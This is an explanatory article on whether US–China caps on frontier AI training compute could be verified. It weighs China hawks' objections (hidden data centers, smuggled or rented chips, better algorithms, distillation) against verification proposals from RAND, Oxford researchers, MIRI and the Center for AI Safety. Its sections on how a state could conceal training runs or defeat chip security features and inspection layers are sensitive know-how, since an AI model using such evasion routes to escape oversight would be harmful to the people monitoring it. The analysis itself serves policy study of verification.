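# Hidden Computing Power and Better Algorithms as Objections to Verifying Limits on Frontier AI

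## What a limit on frontier AI would restrict, and what verification must show

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some researchers and politicians want the United States and China to agree to limit how powerful they make these models, because they fear that future ones could escape human control or make it far easier to produce weapons and cyberattacks. Most proposals would cap the computing power, measured as the total amount of calculation, that a developer may use to train one model. Each government would then need a way to check that the other was complying. Many China hawks, who think US policy should prioritize keeping or widening the American lead over China, argue that no such way exists, since a cheater could train in secret or find methods that need less computing power. Researchers who study verification think the problem is hard but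 workable.

### Training, inference and AI chips

An AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. In training, computers run huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the parameters a little at a time to improve its predictions. A frontier developer does this for weeks or months on thousands of processors that work together as one machine. Running the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and it also takes a great deal of computing when the model has many millions of users.

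Both jobs run on AI chips, processors that perform enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. The same chip can train a model one day and serve customers the next, which complicates inspection.

Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled staff, and an agreement could in principle restrict any of these. But datasets and algorithms are easy to copy, and a better training method may exist only in a few engineers' heads. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity.

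AI chips also come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Chip accounting relies on this concentration to track chips from factory to data center and compare the declared stock with the number made. Supply is less concentrated for China, which is building its own chip industry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could buy under license. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to develop its own chips, which he guessed was "probably many years behind". Even so, a count based only on Nvidia's and TSMC's records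 would miss chips made in Chinese factories.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100. The A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second, so in a week at full speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

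For language models there is a widely used rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward costs about twice as much again, or four more. (Some models use only part of their parameters for any given token, and for those the rule counts only the parameters in use.)

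By this rule, training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training compute can also be estimated from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. If a real run achieves 40 percent of that, 2,000 H100s would need about 87 days to train this model. Comparing the two estimates provides a simple consistency check. If the developer declares this model but the records show 2,000 H100s busy for 174 days, either the run was twice as large as declared, the chips ran much less efficiently than assumed, or they spent half their time on something else.

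The rule covers the main training run, which developers call pre-training. Experts disagree about whether a limit should also count the compute used afterward. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that later refinements, such as fine-tuning on a smaller set of chosen examples, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They still recommend counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the total, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. A recital to the EU's AI Act, by contrast, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler's percentages date from 2024. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, so a treaty that counted only pre-training would now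 leave out a good deal of the compute.

### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a run is banned or must be declared and monitored. The thresholds governments have enacted so far only require declaration and monitoring. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The invented model above, at 6 × 10^24 FLOP, would fall below this threshold, but training it on twice as many tokens would put it above.

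President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Companies training models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, describe how they protected the finished model from theft, and share the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make it misbehave. The order also required owners of computing clusters above a certain speed to report them, whatever they ran there. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Heim and Koessler point to an early draft of a Chinese AI law that lists training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", so the idea of regulating AI by training compute is familiar in both countries.

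None of these rules forbids training a model, and Heim and Koessler think that is the right way to use training compute. They call it an imperfect proxy for risk but a good "initial filter" for identifying which models regulators should examine more closely. Training compute tends to rise with capability, is easy to calculate, and can be estimated by a developer before training starts. Outsiders can also check it. For instance, a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without learning the customer's secrets.

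That last merit depends on who the outsider is. A regulator in Brussels can demand records from a cloud company and fine it for lying, but an American inspector has no such power over a data center in Guizhou, and the company that runs it may answer to the government whose conduct is in question. The stakes would also be higher for a threshold in a treaty than for one in a regulation. A few mistakes near the threshold do little harm if crossing it only triggers paperwork. But if rivals must stop there, each has reason to go right up to it and to suspect the other of having crossed it.

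### What a verifier has to show

Suppose the two countries agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP and to declare all large data centers. The agreement would work only if four things were true, and evidence for one of them often doesn't support the others.

Verification must show that declared runs match their descriptions. If a developer reports a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an inspector needs grounds to believe that it was not three times that size, or one stage of a larger project whose other stages appear under different names. The consistency check between model and hardware helps, provided that the records it uses are genuine.

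Verification must show that declared data centers do no undeclared work. This is hard because training and inference use the same chips. An inspector who has counted every processor in a building knows how much computing it could do but very little about what it did. Inspecting the computations directly would settle the matter, but it could also expose the operator's models, customers' data and perhaps military secrets. This is why there is interest in workload verification, which means checking what a declared data center's chips computed, ideally without revealing any of this information.

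The verifier must also establish that no large undeclared site or stock of chips exists, by comparing chip production with declared holdings and looking for unreported buildings and power lines. On the same assumptions as before, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, while a hidden cluster of 290 would need 27 years. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, 2,900 chips could complete the run in 100 days, so a stricter limit requires inspectors to find smaller sites and stocks. The verifier does not have to account for every chip, but the tolerable gap depends on where the parties set the limit and how long they expect it to last.

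The last requirement is that the threshold must still track capability. Even if inspectors confirmed that both countries stayed below 10^26 FLOP, the agreement might fail because developers had learned to build the feared model with a tenth of the compute. As methods and data improve, algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning that developers need less training compute to reach a given capability. Heim and Koessler acknowledge the problem and expect the link between a given threshold and a given risk to weaken gradually, which would leave regulators time to revise the threshold. Domestic regulators can do that on their own authority, but two rival governments would have to negotiate each revision or write the procedure into the treaty at the start.

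Hidden compute is computing capacity, or use of it, that a party has not declared. It can involve secret sites, untracked chips, or declared sites doing undeclared work. Much of the argument between hawks and verification researchers is about how much hidden compute could exist unnoticed. Few on either side expect inspectors to catch everything. The usual standard in arms control is adequate verification, which means verification good enough to detect a violation that matters in time to respond.

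### US–China talks in 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement that limits frontier AI. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other about accidents.

At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China decided to start a new round of discussions on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Expectations for Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September were low. Trump said beforehand that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

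The visit did produce a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the former the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for the technology. The Chinese State Council's announcement was nearly identical but kept the term AI; *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives both texts. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House had not defined an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, who welcomed dialogue but rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Kratsios would presumably see an inspection regime for data centers as such a scheme.

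About a week after the visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

By November the administration sounded warmer. Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that, a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would oblige them to use it. The same article cited Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might begin with small exchanges of non-sensitive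 technical information but warned that distrust could hinder even those.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Before the meeting, Trump told a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" of AI. In a Fox News interview the same day, he said that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) reported both remarks. According to the Chinese embassy's account, which the article also covered, Xi called for closer coordination and for human control of the technology, but the article noted that the account contained no specific new rules.

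Bessent described the most concrete result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week later neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and does not limit what anyone may train.

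Competition over chips continued, and in the week of the Shenzhen meeting the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, as AsiaOne reported. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their unfinished business there is mostly trade, namely the tariff cuts they have been negotiating and a truce that expires on January 10, 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

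## Why China hawks say such limits cannot be verified

Some opponents of a limit would reject it no matter how well inspectors could check it. In September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the AI industry to slow down, Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). For others, the decision depends on whether the limit can be verified. Amodei, whose company Anthropic develops the Claude models, supports a pause in frontier development only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). China hawks who argue from verification tell people who share his position that no treaty could meet this condition.

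### The argument in the hawks' own terms

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most sweeping version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They think the US and Chinese governments make a category error when they treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and a treaty can cap. They see AI as a general-purpose capability, and the contest over it as one between industrial bases. One model can draft legal documents, phishing emails and protein designs on the same day, and an inspector who checked between tasks would find nothing changed. Countries compete over time on AI chips (GPU-hours), the parameters of finished models (weights), engineering talent and electricity. Dodge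 and Hochberg write that none of these is "amenable to inspections or ceilings".

Dodge and Hochberg's evidence is the record of American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Buyers have evaded these controls by smuggling chips and renting cloud computing, and Dodge and Hochberg conclude that enforcing a treaty would be hopeless. They disclose in an end note that the AI model Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing these arguments, and that they edited it.

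The items on their list differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. Weights fit on a few drives and skilled people can travel, so a ceiling on either would be very hard to check. GPU-hours are chips multiplied by time, and inspectors can count chips. The example of the versatile model is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns what people do with a model after training, which inspectors don't need to know to verify a cap on training compute. An example about chips would be stronger, since they can also switch tasks unnoticed.

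Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a narrower claim and has more experience with treaties. He was the State Department's lead expert on US–Russia arms control policy in Trump's first term and later led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council. Shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, he wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China was very unlikely to accept meaningful constraints and that, if it did, any agreement would be "impossible to verify". The article doesn't argue separately for this last claim, but it describes how Chinese developers obtain American computing power: they buy chips through gaps in the rules, rent them in the cloud, smuggle them through third countries, or make their own with American tools. Each of these methods would also make it harder for an inspector to count the chips.

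### The objection step by step

Few hawks set the argument out in full. Put together from these writers and others who share parts of their view, it runs as follows:

1. A country could train a model above the limit in data centers it has not declared, or in declared ones doing undeclared work.
2. It could use chips that nobody has tracked, or rent chips abroad.
3. With better algorithms, it could build the feared model while staying under the limit, and would have nothing to hide.
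4. Inspectors would therefore miss some of the developments that the limit exists to prevent, or discover them too late.
5. A single one of these could give the country a decisive lead.
6. No country should restrain itself on terms that let a rival gain a decisive lead unnoticed.

So no limit of this kind is safe to sign.

The hawks themselves say surprisingly little about hidden sites. Dodge and Hochberg and McGuire do not mention secret data centers. The bluntest statement on concealment comes from Anthropic, whose June 2026 report described training runs as "far easier to conceal than missile silos", as quoted by Goldstein (2026) in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The report added that the inputs to training are general-purpose, and that verification regimes for other technologies took decades to build. A hawk can fairly point out that Anthropic holds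 this view even though it wants a coordinated slowdown to be possible and so has every reason to want verification to work.

The hawks' strongest evidence concerns chips. David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that chip smuggling had been massive and the American response minimal. His testimony (Feith 2026, in *AI and the American Dream*) cites an independent estimate that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. Even the lower figure is ten times the 29,000 H100s that could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Feith also described Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Virginia. Those chips never enter China, so even a perfect count of the chips in China would miss them.

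The chips in these figures escaped export controls, but they would not necessarily escape a treaty, which could begin by requiring China to declare its whole stock, including smuggled chips. The United States would then need its own figure to check the declaration against, and the top of this estimate is more than five times the bottom. A declaration that left out several hundred thousand chips could still fall well within that range.

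Undeclared sites and untracked chips also depend on each other more than listing them as separate premises suggests. A secret building is harmless without chips, and a large stock of secret chips needs a building and a power supply. A cheater who uses a secret site therefore has to hide both the building and the chips, while the verifier needs to find only one. However, a cheater who rents chips abroad or does undeclared work inside a declared site may have no building to hide.

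The premise about algorithms, unlike the one about hidden computing power, involves no cheating. If a better algorithm allowed the feared model to be trained with less computing power than the threshold, inspectors would correctly certify that everyone was complying. A limit could instead apply to some measure of the model itself, but choosing one is difficult. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text before any reinforcement learning. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone could miss whatever a model gains at that stage.

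Hawks more often raise a related worry, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that does this gets some of the benefit of the compute that went into the stronger model without using that compute itself. In September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese labs of systematically extracting data from American competitors, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry defended distillation as standard industry practice. McGuire and Feith both call it large-scale theft. But distillation supports the argument against treaties less than other advances in method do, because it mainly helps a follower catch up. If both countries had stopped at the same level, there would be no stronger model to copy.

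Whether one violation could be decisive depends on how fast a hidden project could move. Goldstein quotes Anthropic's warning that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". McGuire put the American lead at eight months. If American developers stopped, Chinese developers who secretly continued at their present pace would catch up in about eight months and then pull ahead. A secret project would probably take longer, because it would have fewer chips and staff. But many people in the field expect AI to do a growing share of AI research, and if they are right, a violator's small lead could grow quickly.

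This also answers the objection that a rival can build dangerous models just as well without a treaty. Without one, the United States would be racing too, whereas a treaty that restrained only the United States would stop the faster competitor and let the slower one continue.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that inspectors would miss the cheating it describes. Its first three premises describe what a cheater could do. To conclude that a limit is unsafe, one also needs some idea of how likely each evasion is to succeed at the necessary scale, and for how long. Dodge and Hochberg, McGuire and Feith don't estimate this.

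### What skeptics mean by "impossible"

Dodge and Hochberg come closest to saying that verification is impossible in principle. They call meaningful verification "almost impossible against an adversary regime" and write that AI cannot meet the necessary condition of visibility at all. If they are right, better inspection technology would change little, because the problem lies in the nature of AI. Elsewhere in the article, outside the section that Claude drafted, they add, "Proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible." This is a different reason, because companies can choose to reveal what they now keep secret.

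McGuire's "impossible" applies to present conditions. McGuire wants Washington to tighten export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then have more reason to accept limits that also bound the United States, and would be more likely to comply because it would fear "detection and reprisal", which superior American models would make possible. The article doesn't explain how those models would detect a hidden training run. Perhaps McGuire expects them to help American intelligence agencies sift satellite images or break into Chinese networks. The proposal would change China's incentives more than the inspectors' tools.

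Researchers who favor verification also accept that much of the necessary equipment does not yet exist. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found that some agreements could rely on existing hardware, while others would need major investment in new devices. It concluded that, with serious effort, governments could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years. These findings are consistent with McGuire's claim about 2026. The two sides disagree about whether the equipment or China's willingness to comply has to change first. If equipment is the main obstacle, governments should start building it now, whichever country is ahead, but it would not be enough if the main obstacle is China's unwillingness to comply.

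A third kind of skeptic could accept that verification is technically possible but still reject it because it would expose secrets. Mark Daley examines this problem in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay for War on the Rocks, a website on defense and foreign policy, though Daley is not simply making the hawks' case. Daley asks of a sample agreement what inspectors must observe, who must reveal it, what else inspectors would learn, and whether they would detect a breach soon enough. Under the agreement, a joint secretariat receives narrowly defined records of chip use, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for access when something looks wrong. The records are deliberately narrow because an inspector who could see everything would catch more violations but would also be in the best position to spy on the industry.

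Confidentiality can limit even friendly inspection. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had still seen the evidence and could publish its main conclusions. But Anthropic had let METR in, and a Chinese inspector would meet far more resistance. The example applies mostly to limits that require outsiders to examine research methods. An inspector who only needs to know how many operations a cluster performed can do the job with much less information.

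Both sides may also distrust the inspection equipment. Feith told the Senate that Chinese-made components in American data centers, such as power inverters and servers, could allow remote manipulation. Anyone who shares this fear is unlikely to welcome a monitoring device that Chinese engineers helped design, and Chinese officials would presumably feel the same about an American one.

### Dean Ball's questions about a bilateral pause

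In March 2026 Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, put five questions to people who want to pause or stop AI development, which Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* reproduced. They need no particular view of China. Ball asked:

- what exactly the pause would have to achieve before it could end, who would decide whether it had, and what would happen if the two countries disagreed;
- whether the United States would need capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories, data centers or labs in other countries;
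- whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers, or find some other way to keep them at home;
- how advocates would deal with the fact that such measures are common in autocracies;
- whether all this means that the agreement should really be global, or at least include every country able to host large data centers.

The hawks' argument leaves out the question of how a pause would end. Even perfect inspection would show only that both countries had stopped. If they could start again only once developers had learned to control more powerful models, for example, the two governments would also need to agree on a test for that. Either could claim to have passed, and the other would have to judge research it might not be allowed to see.

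The questions about money and people extend the worry about untracked chips to third countries. The United States and China could both fully comply with a bilateral agreement at home while American investors and engineers built the forbidden model somewhere else. Tracking chips may be a better way to prevent this than restricting travel, because a frontier researcher who moves abroad still needs tens of thousands of chips. An agreement that tracked chips everywhere would achieve much of what capital controls and travel bans would, without restricting anyone's movement. It would need the cooperation of the countries that make and host the chips, so it would be close to the global agreement that Ball's last question suggests.

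### The tension with export controls

Most China hawks support strict controls on chip exports. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says in a report that the United States and its allies still control the chokepoints that will determine whether China can lead in AI, but that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept them from using these chokepoints fully. Feith thinks the controls are already "biting" and cites complaints from Chinese AI companies about chip shortages.

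But it is hard to keep chips from a rival if you cannot track them. This problem is greatest for Dodge and Hochberg, who cite leaky controls as evidence that a treaty is unenforceable but then recommend strict controls on the whole supply chain, including "the chips already in the wild". To control those chips, someone would have to know where they are. Feith supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require makers of advanced chips to adopt technical measures to detect and prevent diversion. One such measure is location verification, which checks that a chip is where its owner says it is. If it worked well enough to stop smugglers, it could also help an inspector confirm a declaration.

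Some supporters of a slowdown face the same tension. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant "controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The following June, Anthropic stressed in a report how easily a developer could hide a training run.

McGuire answers that the leaks are "a policy choice". Washington could close the loopholes if it wanted to, so they do not prove that chips cannot be tracked. This argument defends export controls, but it also weakens the case against a treaty, since governments could also choose to close the loopholes to verify compliance.

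A better reply is that export controls can be useful even when they only partly succeed, while a cap on training runs needs stricter enforcement. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* cites an estimate that China has access to one-seventh as much computing power as the United States. To hawks, that is a considerable achievement despite the smuggling. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI, but most hawks would settle for slowing it down. Under a cap, however, one-seventh of American computing power is far more than a single run above the threshold would need, and a leak that barely alters the balance between the two countries could provide enough computing power for a decisive violation.

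Export controls and treaties also differ in what happens when they fail. The United States would lose some of its lead if export controls leaked but could keep developing AI, whereas under a treaty its rival secretly violated, it may have stopped while the rival continued.

Export controls are also easier to enforce because they apply mainly to American and allied companies, which American courts and regulators can reach. A treaty would have to cover chips made in China as well. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is only 1 or 2 percent of American production, but a B300 is considerably faster than an H100, so even 62,000 would be more than enough for a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP. American licensing rules and tracking devices would not reveal where those chips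 went. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories or their records, which would require the Chinese government's consent.

This reply makes the hawks' position consistent, but they must give up the claim that computing power cannot be inspected and say instead that it is currently tracked too loosely for a treaty. Tighter tracking for export controls would then also make a treaty somewhat easier to verify. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that also supplied Feith's estimate of Huawei's production, recommended in 2026 that the United States both preserve its lead in AI and use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

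## Why verification researchers say they can

Verification researchers accept that a cheater could try everything on the hawks' list, but they argue that hiding a frontier project would mean hiding thousands of chips, the electricity to run them for months and the work of hundreds of people. Inspectors don't need one perfect check if they have several imperfect ones that detect different traces of the project.

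*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack's team at Oxford and elsewhere, compares AI with cyber weapons, for which verification may be nearly impossible. Someone can build a cyber weapon in any country with a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware, but in 2025 even a moderately important AI system cost at least tens of millions of dollars to train.

The supply of chips is also finite, so each chip that inspectors account for leaves one fewer for a secret project. A secret factory could make chips that inspectors don't know about, but its money and engineers would most likely have to come from the country's known chip industry.

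Combining checks can raise the chance of catching a violation. Suppose three checks each have an even chance of catching one. If they fail independently, a cheater gets past all three only one time in eight. But if the same precaution defeats all of them, three checks are no better than one.

### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) work out how such checks could fit together. Their working paper for RAND, an American research organization, draws on 18 interviews with experts. It covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they assume that the government under inspection may be determined to cheat.

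Verification researchers divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of chips, with two checks for each. For declared uses, verifiers check that the work matches its description and obeys the rules. For undeclared uses, they check that declared data centers do no other large-scale work and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. Under a simple cap on training compute, verifiers can check that declared work obeys the rules just by comparing the declared amount of compute with the limit.

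A cheater needs to defeat only one of these four checks and will presumably choose the easiest. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance at the weakest point. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden data centers, a careful cheater would build a hidden data center and face a 30 percent risk. Better checks on declarations would not change that. (The rule leaves out a cheater who combines several small violations of different kinds.)

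Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to strengthen every point at once. Each layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four checks, so a complete layer could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The most direct view of what the chips compute | Hackers can probably defeat current versions, and replacing chips is expensive |
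| Network taps | A separate record of the data passing between chips | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use, that can expose undeclared work | Small violations can hide within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Deliberate reports from insiders, with little new technology | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
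| Interviews with staff | Slips and inconsistencies from people who did not mean to reveal anything | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence that a country can gather without the other's cooperation | Third parties cannot easily check it |

Taps and sensors reveal nothing about buildings where they aren't installed, so for hidden sites the technical layers would rely on tracking chips from the factory onward, or on chips and servers designed to block forbidden work. The human layers rely on AI projects involving many people. The published credits list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centers.

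The layers could also protect one another. A government that wanted to sabotage the security features in its chips would need engineers to do it, and anyone at the chip company who learned of the change could report it. One of the experts interviewed, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that a change to an existing chip design normally goes through several rounds of approval and becomes known to many people at the company.

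Still, the six layers are not fully independent. A government could confine a project to a small group of loyal, closely watched people, which would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence together. Baker and colleagues mention this tactic, and they expect all three of these human layers to become less effective as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people need to know about a project. This is a problem because the human layers are also the ones that governments could set up soonest.

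### What a few years of work would involve

Harack's team forecast that rules for data centers could become verifiable within a few years. In July 2025 they estimated that a crash program covering a few key data centers might take about one year, and that sturdier systems covering more chips would take one to three years of intense work.

Two things would have to be built: verification hardware for data centers and a neutral data center for testing. The hardware would produce cryptographic commitments, short strings of characters that a country could hand over while keeping its data secret. If the country later presented the data for testing, the string would prove that the data hadn't changed. Both countries would build, guard and monitor the neutral data center. The real models and data would go there for testing, and only the results would come out. Inspectors would also have to examine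 the hardware in every data center the agreement covered and keep watching it for tampering.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that might produce the commitments. Another option is to attach new devices to the network, which might take as little as several months to design, build and install. Adding new features to the chips would take several years, since manufacturers would have to redesign them and then replace much of the existing stock.

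These verification methods are all meant to solve the secrecy problem Daley raised. Harack's team doubt that governments could rely on espionage instead. Satellites can show roughly how big a data center is, and spies may sometimes learn more, but neither can reliably track what a rival's chips compute. A government that discovered a violation this way might also keep quiet to protect its source.

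The team made the pessimistic assumptions that developers could train a model across scattered data centers almost as efficiently as in one, that algorithms would improve rapidly, and that a treaty might have to cover armies and intelligence agencies using AI for secret work. A hawk therefore can't dismiss their conclusion by pointing to distributed training or better algorithms. But these assumptions make verification a much bigger job, because inspectors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. The team also admit that it is "not yet fully clear" that anyone can build the neutral data center. Their estimate of a few years is an informed guess, since nobody has tried such a project.

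### A draft agreement with much lower limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders argue that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, has gone as far as drafting a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward such AI, possibly for decades. Their limits are far stricter than any existing threshold:

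- The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.
- It would ban further training of a finished model, including any model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and could use only training methods on an approved list.
- Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need neither.
- Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

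The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they call their numbers best guesses.

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, move large concentrations of them into monitored facilities and track new ones as they left the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would help with the search. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, mainly to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods.

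By the earlier H100 arithmetic, a cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the 16-chip rule makes sense. But the same cluster could pass 10^22 FLOP in 18 days and reach the limit on further training in about six months, so the rule protects the main ban much better than it protects the other two limits.

These thresholds also require inspectors to detect smaller runs than Baker and colleagues planned for. Their six layers are designed for projects that use thousands of chips, but about 290 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. Sensors with a wide margin of error might detect a run of 10^26 FLOP but miss one a hundredth the size. The MIRI draft is meant to close this gap by tracking almost every significant group of chips, which makes it more intrusive and more dependent on finding chips that people have already bought.

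The draft partly answers Dean Ball's question about how a pause would end. Governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving AI safety problems and experts agreed that the methods worked. The United States and China could still disagree about whether these conditions had been met, because the draft gives no test for them.

### Starting with human inspectors

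Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) that verification need not wait for new devices. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. The inspectors could question staff, walk through data centers and read internal messages, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already keep detailed logs of experiments and computing jobs, so much of the work would be giving inspectors access to them.

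This would allow finer rules than a cap on training compute. For example, inspectors could check whether any of the largest computing jobs let AI systems do research on better AI without human direction. To look for projects outside the inspected companies, the two governments would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power that inspectors had seen. They would also check satellite images and electricity data.

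One objection is that such inspectors would learn every trade secret. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak because staff change jobs and publish research, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into networks. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for two decades to count nuclear warheads.

The reply about leaks is only partly convincing. Stealing secrets piecemeal takes time, and a thief may miss the important parts or misunderstand them. An inspector with access to the code could copy all of a rival's best training methods, which would reduce the computing power that a hidden project needed. The comparison with warheads has a similar problem, because counting a warhead doesn't teach anyone how to build one. But the objection would matter much less if both governments feared an uncontrolled race more than they feared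 losing secrets. Choussat and Khoja have that situation in mind.

Whole-lab inspection also works best inside known companies, where the hawks' case is weakest. For hidden projects, it depends on chip records, which the researchers expect to be accurate because so few firms make the chips. The wide range of the smuggling estimate Feith cited suggests that keeping accurate records would be harder than the researchers imply, at least for chips that have already left the factory.

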